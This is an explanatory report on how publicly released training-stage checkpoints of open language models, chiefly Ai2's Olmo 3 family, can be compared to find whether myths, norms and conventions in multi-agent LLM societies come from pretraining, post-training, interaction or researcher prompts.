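# Open model checkpoints and the training origins of agent-society behaviour

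## Training stages, agent societies and the question of where culture comes from

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) produced by the previous one. They can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point. Most companies release only the final checkpoint or none at all. A few also publish earlier ones, so anyone can run the model as it was before it learned to follow instructions, or before its developers tuned its tone and conduct.

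Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how groups of agents behave. When several language-model agents share an environment with little or nothing to do, they tend to coin names, divide up work, set rules and write stories that other agents take up. The stories aren't in the agents' instructions. They may come from the human writing the model was first trained on, from the later stages that turned it into an assistant, from the agents' dealings with one another, or from hints in the prompts and tools that the researchers supplied. Running the same group on each checkpoint in turn is one way to tell these sources apart, but interpreting the results requires knowing what happens at each training stage.

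### From raw text to assistant

Developers call the order of stages a training recipe, and recipes differ. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one as pretraining, then fine-tuning, then preference tuning, with a form of reinforcement learning for subjects where a computer can check the answer. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has a well-documented recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists much of the models' data source by source. The post-training figures below are for the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

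**Pretraining** begins with random weights and a very large amount of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes likelier. Written out, training maximises

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

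where $u_i$ is the $i$-th token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can look back on, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. The formula has no term for truth, kindness or usefulness. A model improves its score by learning how sermons go just as it does by learning how recipes go, and web-scale text holds plenty of both. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions of the same kind.

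**Midtraining** keeps the same objective as pretraining but changes the data. For Olmo 3 this stage lasts 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the length of pretraining. The developers chose data to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, plus some good web pages to keep the model from drifting too far. About 8% of the mix consists of thinking traces (worked reasoning written by other models), and about 6% consists of instructions with their answers. A "base" checkpoint from this recipe has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text. Small amounts of late data can also affect a model's behaviour. When Ettinger and colleagues left the special markers that delimit chat turns in the data for a trial run, the model printed those markers in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. They then removed the markers. A short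 further stage teaches the model to handle long documents, and two thirds of its data comes from the midtraining mix.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses that developers want. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but it now rewards reproducing those responses. Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, roughly 70% of them mathematics, science or code. Other models wrote most of the responses. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote them for much of the mathematics and code, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote them for chat and safety prompts. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses that named other developers, but this kind of filter cannot remove the other models' phrasing or any taste they have in stories.

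**Preference tuning** shows the model two responses to one prompt, a better and a worse, and rewards it for widening the gap between them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one; $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the checkpoint it started from; $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to $\pi_0$. For 200,000 prompts, Olmo 3's developers took the chosen response from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion weights. This stage therefore trains Olmo 3 to write more like the stronger model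 than the weaker one, in whatever ways the two differ, whereas the textbook purpose of the stage is to make models socially acceptable.

**Reinforcement learning** (RL) no longer uses example answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores each, and training makes a response more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its own score minus the group's average. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3's set, about four fifths cover mathematics, code and precise instructions, where a program can check the responses. The rest are general chat, where another language model grades each response between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without. Fiction enters through these chat prompts, which came partly from logs of real users. Role-play was so common that one character's name appeared 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 samples before the developers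 capped each character at ten. If any part of this recipe could reward a preference for a certain kind of story, the chat scores given without a reference answer seem the most likely place, though Ettinger and colleagues did not test for it.

Van Duijn and colleagues list as open questions whether pretraining or post-training (everything from SFT onward) matters more for the finished model, and whether post-training does much beyond finding a good interface to what the model already knows.

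### Agent societies and cultural content

An agent is a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and feeds the results back in. An agent society is a group of agents that interact over many turns and can affect what the others see. Three agents with a shared notebook are therefore a society, as is an agents-only social network such as Moltbook, but a million separate chats with one model are not. Societies also vary in how much their designers dictate. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) distinguishes open-ended environments, where agents shape their own goals and form their own ties, from joint tasks and competitive games. Most reports of culture come from open-ended environments.

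Cultural content means the themes, norms, rituals, myths or conventions that a group's members share and pass on. One agent's poem becomes cultural content only when other agents adopt it.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) applies these definitions in a small simulation from the University of Bristol. Its design draws on swarm robotics, in which simple machines that communicate little produce complicated group behaviour, and gives the agents a minimal environment. Three agents run for 100 cycles. At the start of each cycle, an agent gets a system prompt, "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", and a message giving the cycle number and telling it to continue its work. It remembers nothing from earlier cycles. Eight tools let it look up its own ID and the other agents, read and send messages, and read, write or extend labelled entries in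 a shared text store. It can output up to 5,000 characters per cycle.

The store decays. After every cycle the program scrambles letters and digits in entries and messages, with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve in the entry's age $a$. With the published midpoint of 10 cycles and slope of 0.5, that is

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5(a-10)}}$$

and once $p$ passes 0.95, at about 16 cycles, the entry disappears. A name that first turns up in cycle 10 and is still in use in cycle 60 must therefore have survived through agents reading it, retelling it and writing it down again. Jones and Hauert take this as culture in the sense of the anthropologist Dan Sperber, for whom culture lasts because minds keep rebuilding it, each time with some bias, and not because anyone copies it exactly.

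Jones and Hauert used three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Five runs had one agent from each model, and five had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about the length of a novel. They report that the agents allocated roles, settled on protocols, built imaginary worlds and made myths.

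The protocols are the easiest of these to see. Some groups kept adding to a few long entries. Others filled in a fixed template every cycle, with slots for an overview, a scene, a reflection, a status note and a koan. Labels do not decay until their entry disappears, and two groups used them as a kind of memory, making up as many as 1,690, including `phenomenon_the_tenth_song`. Invented names lasted longest, in some cases for nearly a whole run. In one run the most frequent lasting terms were Cathedral, Pillar, Geometer, Grammarian and Ghost-Garden.

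The evidence for the myths is thinner. Jones and Hauert say that they deliberately held back from discussing what the texts contain, and a language model supplied the labels that make the runs sound religious, such as "Quantum Theologians". Their filter for lasting vocabulary also let through "Unlike", "Latin" and "User". They also cut each run's text into chunks, turned each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning, and tested whether similar passages recur in order at delays longer than 15 cycles. In all ten runs, such passages recurred more than in shuffled versions of the same text. This is decent evidence of long-range structure but weaker evidence of a living tradition, since a template repeated every cycle might well produce some of the same pattern. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they had no run without decay for comparison, and ten runs is a small sample.

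*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a richer design. Its agents live on a two-dimensional grid, where they gather and trade energy, talk, reproduce and die. They have different personality traits and can make text objects that outlast them, which later agents read and alter. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", analyses the logs without intervening. It identified cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and objects that descended from one another in branching lines. Cultural transmission is stricter than in the Bristol study because agents die and newcomers have to learn from what they left. But the AI Anthropologist was trained on much the same kind of human text as the agents, so it may be quick to label a text a constitution because it reads like one.

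### Four candidate sources

The most obvious source of culture in agent societies is the pretraining text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that agents built on language models bring such a strong prior from human language that seemingly emergent structure in their self-referential talk may be inherited from the corpus. The same argument applies to myths. The paper's remedy is to do without language models and let agents develop signals over a bare artificial channel. Jones and Hauert address the same concern in their vocabulary counts by setting aside any term that occurs in more than one run, because it may reflect the model's own leanings.

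Post-training is the second candidate. Its effect on the Bristol agents shows when the prompt lacks a directive. Jones and Hauert found that the default helpful assistant then checks its ID, its inbox and the store, sees that no one has set a task, and stops. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that fine-tuning also shapes a model's persona. A persona inclined towards wonder or agreeing with people would affect a long exchange between agents.

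Culture may also come from the interaction itself. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handle a simulated emergency in which each knows only part of the situation and messages are tightly limited. Under this pressure, when the model was able enough and the agents could review what had happened afterwards, they developed new non-English languages with productive grammar that newcomers could learn. Such languages seem unlikely to have come ready-made from the training corpus. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured the effect of shared history more directly. They ran fifty agents on three simulated social platforms, saved them at intervals, and gave a saved copy of one agent the memories that another had built up. Across twenty pairs, the recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way toward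 the donor's.

Swapping the written persona prompts instead moved it nearly as far. The last candidate source is therefore whatever people supply, including tool descriptions. Bristol's prompt mentioned a cycle number, and almost every group began labelling its entries by cycle, with 40% to 98% of output appearing under such labels. When Jones and Hauert used the directive "Research create play!", the agents tended to start with project management or mock academic papers. In Bristol, the tool descriptions were longer than the two prompts combined.

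Run the same society on successive checkpoints of one model, and the four sources predict different things.

| Source | On successive checkpoints | On repeated runs of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Content is there on the base model and stays, unless a later stage suppresses it | Recurs from run to run |
| Post-training habits | Little on the base model, then a jump at SFT, preference tuning or RL | Recurs from run to run |
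| Interaction | No particular stage; content appears once the model can keep up the exchange | Details differ between runs, build up over turns, and vanish if agents cannot read one another |
| Prompts and tools | Content follows the wording at every checkpoint, more closely once the model obeys instructions | Recurs, and changes when researchers change the wording |

The third and fourth rows complicate the second. In *GlossoGen*, the weaker models could not create a language, though some could pick up an existing one. A stage that makes a model more capable could therefore let agents produce something new by interacting, and the new behaviour would jump at that stage even though no training example contained it. Similarly, a base model may ignore the prompt "Explore and play!" while an SFT model obeys it, so a theme that came from the prompt would also seem to start at SFT. A jump shows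 when a behaviour appears, but working out what the stage contributed takes further experiments.

### Why one finished model cannot settle it

Researchers can make some progress without checkpoints. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions because they considered a finding from a single run an anecdote. Of the 37 parameters they measured, 32 held steady across runs, and some pairs of agents became lasting partners in several worlds, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Repeating runs helps distinguish regularities from accidents. Researchers can then reword the prompt, isolate the agents from one another or transplant memories to estimate how much the last two sources contribute.

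Pretraining and post-training act on the same weights, so their effects remain mixed together in the finished model. In TerraLingua, for example, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." The scriptural style may come from aphorisms in the pretraining corpus, from preference tuning that rewarded neat antithesis, or from life in a world where agents die and objects last. The agent may also simply be echoing the designers' vocabulary. More runs on GPT-5.1 could show whether such lines are common, but not when the model learned to write them.

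Comparing different finished models can't show which part of training produced a behaviour, because too much differs between them at once. The Bristol agents sometimes guessed what the store might contain before they had read any entries. Claude and Kimi tried labels such as `current_project`, while Gemini tried `dream_log` and `Project:Echoes of the Void`. All three had the same prompt and tools, so the difference must come from the models. But Google's corpus, fine-tuning data and reward signals all differ from Moonshot's and Anthropic's, and none of the three companies publishes its full training details. Alisch and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they changed models and persona sets. The tendency of the same pairs to re-form exceeded chance under their stricter test only in the original configuration, and they could not tell from the comparison which part of a model's training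 was responsible. Two neighbouring checkpoints of one model, however, share all their training up to a known point and differ by a single stage.

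## Which models publish their checkpoints, and what each release contains

A researcher can compare two neighbouring checkpoints only if the developer has published both, and many developers of well-known open-weight models have not. Alibaba, for example, has released the finished Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights but not its base model, the version that existed before it was trained as an assistant. Only a few groups publish the checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the fullest set.

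### Olmo 3 and its branches

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B (7 billion and 32 billion weights). According to Ettinger and colleagues, the release includes every intermediate checkpoint and the final model of each stage, along with the training code, logs and data. Ai2 published the data as pools and as mixes. The pools hold everything it collected and cleaned, with about 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for the long-document stage. The mixes, which Ai2 reconstructed from its records of the runs, hold the tokens the models trained on. Ai2 also offers samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

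The finished models of each size descend from one base model by different routes:

- Think, which writes out its reasoning: base, SFT, DPO, RL.
- Instruct, which gives short answers and can call tools: base, Think's SFT, a further SFT of its own, DPO, RL.
- RL-Zero, at 7B only: base, then RL directly.

Ai2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint because this raised a trial 7B model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, and the model still gave brief answers with no leftover reasoning. The Instruct SFT checkpoint has therefore been trained on two datasets of more than 2 million examples each, and comparing it with the base model measures their combined effect. Think SFT is the right baseline for isolating the effect of the Instruct data. A habit that Instruct agents share may have come from the reasoning data used two training stages earlier.

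RL-Zero skips SFT and preference tuning. Ai2 trained separate versions on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, plus one on a mix of all four. The chat version is probably the most useful for studying culture, because a language model supplies its rewards and it has not been trained on example answers since midtraining. If agents running on it told one another more stories than agents running on the base model, SFT could not be the reason. Ai2 also ran a control with random rewards. Benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests the gains from real rewards didn't come from memorised test answers.

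However, RL's effect depends on the training that came before it. Ettinger and colleagues applied RL to two early midtrained models and found that the one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers. RL also has no fixed stopping point. Ai2 trained the first 32B Think model for 750 RL steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Ai2 said it stopped there for lack of computing power, while scores were still rising. Between those steps, the model's score on a strict test of instruction following rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, while its general chat score fell by five points. Measuring the effect of RL at step 750 would therefore have missed much of the change.

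Some of the published stage-end checkpoints are averages. For the 32B model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights, then averaged the last three saved steps of the long-document stage to make the base model. The Think SFT checkpoint blends two runs with different learning rates. No run passed through these averaged states, so a small jump between the last within-stage step and the published endpoint may come from the averaging. The 7B model had a single midtraining run, so its training history is a little easier to trace.

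### How much assistant text a base model has read

Assistant-like text enters Olmo 3's base model during midtraining, but some of it probably arrives earlier, in the pretraining data.

Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining data, is 76% web pages and 14% academic PDFs. The rest is mostly code, with some mathematics and research papers and a little Wikipedia text. The web crawls run to the end of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, so some pages will contain chatbot output. Ettinger and colleagues do not estimate how many.

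Ai2's choice of pages probably adds to the effect. It scored each page with a small quality classifier, which it trained using four collections as examples of good text. Three of them (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbots' answers, and the fourth, ELI5, holds people's explanations from Reddit. Higher-scoring pages appeared more often in the training mix. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Pages that read like helpful answers may well have been more likely to be included, though Ettinger and colleagues did not measure this. Ai2 also tilted the mix towards science and software because small trial models trained that way scored better on benchmarks. If a group's myths come from pretraining text, this choice affects which myths are available.

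Ai2 did keep ready-made questions, answers and chat out of pretraining. It saved them for midtraining, where small datasets have an outsized effect on test scores. Adding up the sources in Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, the midtraining data, shows that those Ai2 labels synthetic supply about 58% of the tokens. The label covers more than assistant prose. One set, Flan, consists of benchmark questions poured into templates. But other models wrote most of the synthetic text:

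| Midtraining material | Model that wrote or rewrote it | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics pages, rewritten | Qwen 3 | 7.4% |
| Quiz questions made from Reddit threads | GPT-4o mini | 5.9% |
| Reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages | Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.0% |
| Worked reasoning on mathematics, code and puzzles | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 1.0% |

The mix also contains reasoning written by QwQ, Gemini and other models. About 1.1 billion tokens come from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project. This data consists of about 1.45 million conversations in which an assistant answers a person. The turns are separated by blank lines instead of chat markers, and the model trains on the conversations as ordinary documents.

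For the long-document stage, Ai2 had its earlier assistant, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, write exercises about terms from scientific papers, then inserted the exercises into the papers at random points. Some exercises took the form of a debate, a game show, a dinner party or a film scene. Papers containing these exercises make up 12% of the stage's tokens, so the exercises themselves make up less.

Ai2 added instruction data during midtraining, before the published Olmo 3 base model was finished, so a behaviour that appears on that model can't be attributed to human writing without further evidence. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is a better starting point because it predates that data, but it is a weaker model. Midtraining raised the 7B model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, and an agent that cannot keep track of a task may produce little culture. Running the same society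 on both checkpoints would at least show whether midtraining affects the behaviour.

### What goes into the later stages

The stages after the base model share much of their material. Prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, appear in the SFT, preference-tuning and RL data of both Think and Instruct. The preference-tuning prompts come mostly from the Instruct SFT set. Some of the RL chat prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT data, which GPT-4.1 rewrote for clarity. The stages differ mainly in the training signal and the model that wrote the answers.

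Instruct's SFT answers come from different sources than Think's. Ai2 started with the SFT set it had used for OLMo 2, removed the reasoning from examples that had it, and replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. It then added about 228,000 examples of tool use. In most of these, OpenAI models, including GPT-5, generated the user's request, the assistant's replies and the tool's output. In a smaller set, an assistant used real search tools. Agents in a society typically read and write through tools, so some of Instruct agents' behaviour may come from these examples.

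Think's preference data pairs responses from a strong Qwen model with responses from a very weak one. For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs judged by GPT-4.1, making sure that the candidates included responses from weak models and that the worst response became the rejected one. It also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations, in half of which a model wrote the user's follow-up requests. In the chat examples, Ai2 discarded pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because a model trained on the full set learns to write longer responses. A change in how much Instruct agents say to one another at this stage may simply reflect that filter.

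In RL, a language-model judge scores the chat prompts, including the open-ended ones, which make up about 29% of Instruct's prompt set and 20% of Think's. The judge is Qwen 3 32B, which also wrote the preferred responses for Think's preference tuning and many of those for Instruct's. Any stylistic bias it has can therefore enter during both preference tuning and RL, and a jump at either stage could come from that same bias. The judge has a measurable influence. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model with RL on precise instructions alone, its chat score fell as its instruction score rose, but the chat score held up with the full mix, which includes judged chat.

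A difference between two published checkpoints reflects both the training and the choice of which result to publish. At each stage, Ai2 typically trained several candidates with different settings, ranked them on benchmarks, and then asked the best ones informal test questions, a step it calls "vibe tests". For Instruct, it ran RL from two preference-tuned candidates, one with the best scores and one that did better in the vibe tests, and kept the final model it preferred.

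### OLMo 2, Tülu 3, Apertus and SmolLM

OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, comes in sizes of 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. Its midtraining data included Flan and about 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, much of it synthetic, so its base models aren't free of instruction-style text either. The post-training follows Tülu 3's recipe. For preference tuning, a language model judged responses from a varied pool of other models. RL is the stage that differs most from Olmo 3's. The 1B model had one round of RL on mathematics and precise instructions and another on mathematics alone, all of which a program can check. If the same agent society developed a shared theme at the RL stage of Olmo 3 but not of OLMo 2, the judged chat prompts in Olmo 3's RL could be the cause, but so could its earlier training in writing long reasoning.

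Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta released without the pretraining data. Ai2 published the SFT, preference and RL data, the code, and the model after each stage, so Tülu 3 is fully open only from SFT onward. A researcher can measure what SFT, preference tuning or RL changed, because the checkpoints before and after each stage, and the data used in it, are public. But if agents running on the Llama base model already share a habit, nobody outside Meta can search the pretraining data for its source or retrain the model without the suspected text. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 also went through a midtraining stage, and outsiders cannot check how much assistant text that stage's data contained.

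Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, has 8B and 70B versions and publishes its pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues tested each size at three points late in pretraining, after 12, 13.5 and 15 trillion tokens, and found that mathematics and coding scores rose at every step. The last two phases do much of what Ai2 does in midtraining, and the final one includes Apertus's long-document training. Stage names don't match well between model families, so "the effect of midtraining" can refer to quite different things in two families. Llama 3.1 had its long-document stage before midtraining, Qwen's models had theirs afterwards, and the Chinese model GLM 4.5 did not have one until after SFT.

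SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, went through SFT and preference tuning but no RL, so researchers can use it to study what a recipe without RL produces, but not what RL does. Two other fully open families, Marin from Stanford University and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, publish checkpoints from several stages of training. In January 2026 the K2-V2 project uploaded a new version of its pretraining checkpoint, and Ettinger and colleagues had to update their results. Anyone publishing a comparison of training stages should record which upload they used.

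| Model | Sizes | Stages released, in order | Within-stage steps | Pretraining data public? | Post-training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | Pretraining, midtraining, long documents, SFT, DPO, RL | All, by Ai2's account | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | Think's route up to SFT, then its own SFT, DPO, RL | All, by Ai2's account | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | Base model, then RL | All, by Ai2's account | Yes | Yes |
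| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO, RL | Yes; for the 1B model, every 1,000 updates of midtraining | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RL, starting from Llama 3.1 | Stage ends | No | Yes |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | Pretraining in phases, then an instruction-tuned model | Several points in pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Pretraining, SFT, preference tuning | Several points in pretraining | Yes | Yes |

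Some of the model families in the table share training data. Olmo 3's pretraining mix uses code and mathematics collections that the SmolLM project assembled, and both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 use Tülu 3's data. Similar behaviour in several families is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be if each developer had gathered its data separately.

### Rerunning the recipe

Because the data, code and intermediate weights are public, outsiders can rerun parts of the training themselves. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology repeated the whole 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with a small change to the data. They did this to find out whether one can tell from a finished model that a particular document was in its training set.

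Ai2 released the checkpoint from which the stage begins, including the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next). It also released three complete runs of the stage, each using a different random seed to order the data. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order for one seed and trained their model on the same 12.2 million chunks of text in the same sequence, except for 24,081 chunks in which they placed documents of their own. Those documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. The team sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to include. The control was Ai2's run with the same seed.

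Inserting documents into the training data made them slightly easier for the model to predict. Across 4,832 pairs that the original training data did not contain, the probability of each token in the inserted document rose by an average of about 2% relative to its held-out partner. That is enough to detect a collection of documents but rarely a single one. Even with the control model for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Banaei and colleagues also found that research papers they had never inserted became easier to predict, because training on some papers had made the model better at predicting papers in general. This gain was larger than the additional gain from being inserted. Studies that change the training data and look for a change in behaviour face the same problem, and without matched controls they could easily attribute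 an effect of a whole genre to a particular text.

The team then put both its own model and the control through Ai2's official SFT, preference tuning and RL, with identical data, order and seeds. About 89% of the average effect remained at the end. This bears on where culture comes from, because it shows that a trace of something the model read once in midtraining can outlast all the later stages. However, the evidence comes from a small model and concerns how well the model predicts a text, not what its agents do in a group. The random seed seems to have mattered little. Replacing the control with Ai2's run, which used a different seed, preserved 92% of the advantage over guessing in telling inserted documents from unseen ones.

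Another rerun covers the start of SFT. Using stage-wise checkpoints from two models, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that how models judge the authorship of texts changed during SFT. Checkpoints from the end of each stage can't show how early in the stage such a change occurs. The group cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of Think's SFT for the 32B model, using Ai2's code and prepared data in what it describes as the original order. It published the weights from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. The group wanted to see when the model begins to write that it may be taking a test, but the same files would let someone run an agent society during the first steps of the change from base model to assistant. These steps may not lead exactly to Ai2's published SFT checkpoint, because that checkpoint is a blend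 of two runs.

Cost limits how early in training a rerun can start. Ai2 spent about 47 days on pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage of the 32B model, using up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and about nine days on post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the total at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. At that rate, a 36-hour SFT run on 256 chips costs around $18,000, and an 18-hour preference-tuning job on 64 chips about $2,300. The 21 extra days of RL that produced Olmo 3.1 Think would cost roughly $226,000. A university group could afford to repeat SFT or preference tuning with altered data, but at the 32B size it would normally have to use Ai2's pretrained model unchanged.

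## How comparing checkpoints isolates the effect of a training stage

A researcher can measure what a training stage did to a group of agents by counting how often groups show a behaviour before and after the stage. Making the same counts for agents working alone helps to tell a change in the agents themselves from a change in how they interact.

### Two rates and their differences

An observer must be able to mark the behaviour as present or absent when a run ends, and a single agent must be able to produce it. "Someone writes a story about how the agents' world began, and the story is still in use thirty cycles later" meets both conditions. In a setting like the Bristol simulation, where agents forget everything between cycles and the text store decays, a lone agent can keep a story in use by finding its own entry and writing it out again. "The agents share a myth" doesn't qualify, because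 a single agent can't share a myth.

For a checkpoint $s$, let $G(s)$ be the share of runs in which a group made up of copies of $s$ shows the trait. Let $L(s)$ be the share in which one copy shows it alone, with the same prompts, tools and number of turns, but nobody else's writing to read. If $s-1$ is the checkpoint that the stage started from, the stage effect is

$$E(s) = G(s) - G(s-1)$$

and the part of it due to interaction is

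$$I(s) = [G(s) - L(s)] - [G(s-1) - L(s-1)]$$

The rest, $L(s) - L(s-1)$, is the change in what a copy does alone, and the two parts add up to $E(s)$. The table shows a hypothetical case with invented numbers.

| Checkpoint | Groups, $G$ | Lone copies, $L$ | $G - L$ | Stage effect | Due to interaction | Present in lone copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 8% | 2 | | | |
| SFT | 30% | 25% | 5 | +20 | +3 | +17 |
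| DPO | 60% | 30% | 30 | +30 | +25 | +5 |
| RL | 55% | 45% | 10 | −5 | −20 | +15 |

In this example, SFT gives a single agent a tendency to tell origin stories, and putting agents in a group adds little. DPO hardly changes the single agent, but groups keep a story going twice as often as before, perhaps because agents more readily take up what others write. RL has almost no effect on how often groups keep a story going, but single agents now do so much more often, so being in a group adds less than it did after DPO.

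*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the same double subtraction to real checkpoints playing cooperation games. In one game, each of three players can volunteer to take a loss that secures a benefit for everyone. Models that had been through preference tuning or RL volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than their SFT parents when asked for a single decision, but 7.3 points less often over 200 rounds against copies of themselves. The difference, about −9.9 points, is an interaction effect in the sense used here, and it was negative in all seven model families tested. Testing only single decisions would have given the wrong sign for the change in group behaviour.

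A group of five has five chances to produce a story. If each copy would produce one alone in 10% of runs, at least one of five copies that never communicate would do so in 41% of runs. Comparing the group with a single copy would wrongly attribute the extra 31 points to interaction. The fair baseline is a set of isolated copies as large as the group, which counts as showing the trait if any member does. Even with this baseline, once isolated copies show a trait 95% of the time, interaction can add at most five points, so a later stage that raises $L$ that far will appear to have removed an interaction effect. Reporting $G$ and $L$ alongside the differences lets readers see when this has happened.

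### When the partners change as well

Most comparisons of this kind use self-play, in which every agent runs on the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues point out that moving from one training stage to the next therefore changes the agent, its partners and the history they create at the same time. An SFT agent may write more myths than a base agent because it is more inclined to, or only because it is reading a store full of other SFT agents' myths.

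Mixed groups can separate the two. Let $F(a,b)$ be the rate at which an agent on checkpoint $a$ shows a trait among partners on checkpoint $b$. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an SFT agent among SFT partners retells a myth in 20% of runs and a DPO agent among DPO partners in 50%. The two mixed cells fill in the story:

| | SFT partners | DPO partners |
|---|---|---|
| SFT agent | 20% | 35% |
| DPO agent | 28% | 50% |

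Changing only the agent adds 8 points, and changing only its partners adds 15. The remaining 7 points appear only when both change. In larger groups, a researcher can replace SFT agents with DPO agents one at a time. If a single DPO agent among four SFT agents is enough for a myth to spread, the SFT agents could already adopt stories and only needed another agent to start one. If a myth spreads only when four of the five agents are DPO agents, that would suggest that DPO changed how readily agents adopt myths.

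A model's score can depend heavily on its partner. *SocialRL* (2026) reports how often models reach their goals in simulated social encounters with four different partners. Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal 33.5% of the time with another Qwen2.5-7B and 52.5% of the time with GPT-5.5, a difference of 19 points. Training it with an earlier RL method for social skills raised the first score by 7.7 points. The gain from training also varied with the partner, from 4.4 to 8.0 points.

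*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026) pairs each of thirteen models with the same partner, Qwen3-8B, for 240 tasks. This makes the models comparable, but every score describes a pairing with Qwen3-8B. For a study of culture, a neighbouring checkpoint from the same lineage is a better partner than a fixed outside model, which brings its own habits into the group.

The other remedy is to give every checkpoint the same past, as Liu and colleagues did with records of earlier rounds. For an open-ended society, this would mean saving the text store partway through a run, showing it to the base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints, and sampling many next turns from each. Any difference must then come from how the checkpoints respond to the same text. Alisch and colleagues did the reverse with the transplanted memories described earlier, keeping the model fixed and changing the past.

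Giving every checkpoint the same record tests only one step, so it can't show a feedback loop in which each agent's small embellishment prompts a larger one from the next. The source of the record can also bias the comparison, because a base model shown a log written by RL agents is reading something its own group might never have produced. Drawing equal numbers of logs from each checkpoint's runs reduces this bias. Removing the log to measure its effect also shortens the prompt, so a log of similar length on an unrelated subject would be a better control than an empty store.

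### Stages come in sequence

The effects of the stages sum to the total change. In the invented table, +20, +30 and −5 add up to the 45-point difference between the base model and the final one. The 30 points for DPO are its effect on a model that had already been through this particular SFT, and DPO might have had a different effect on a different parent model.

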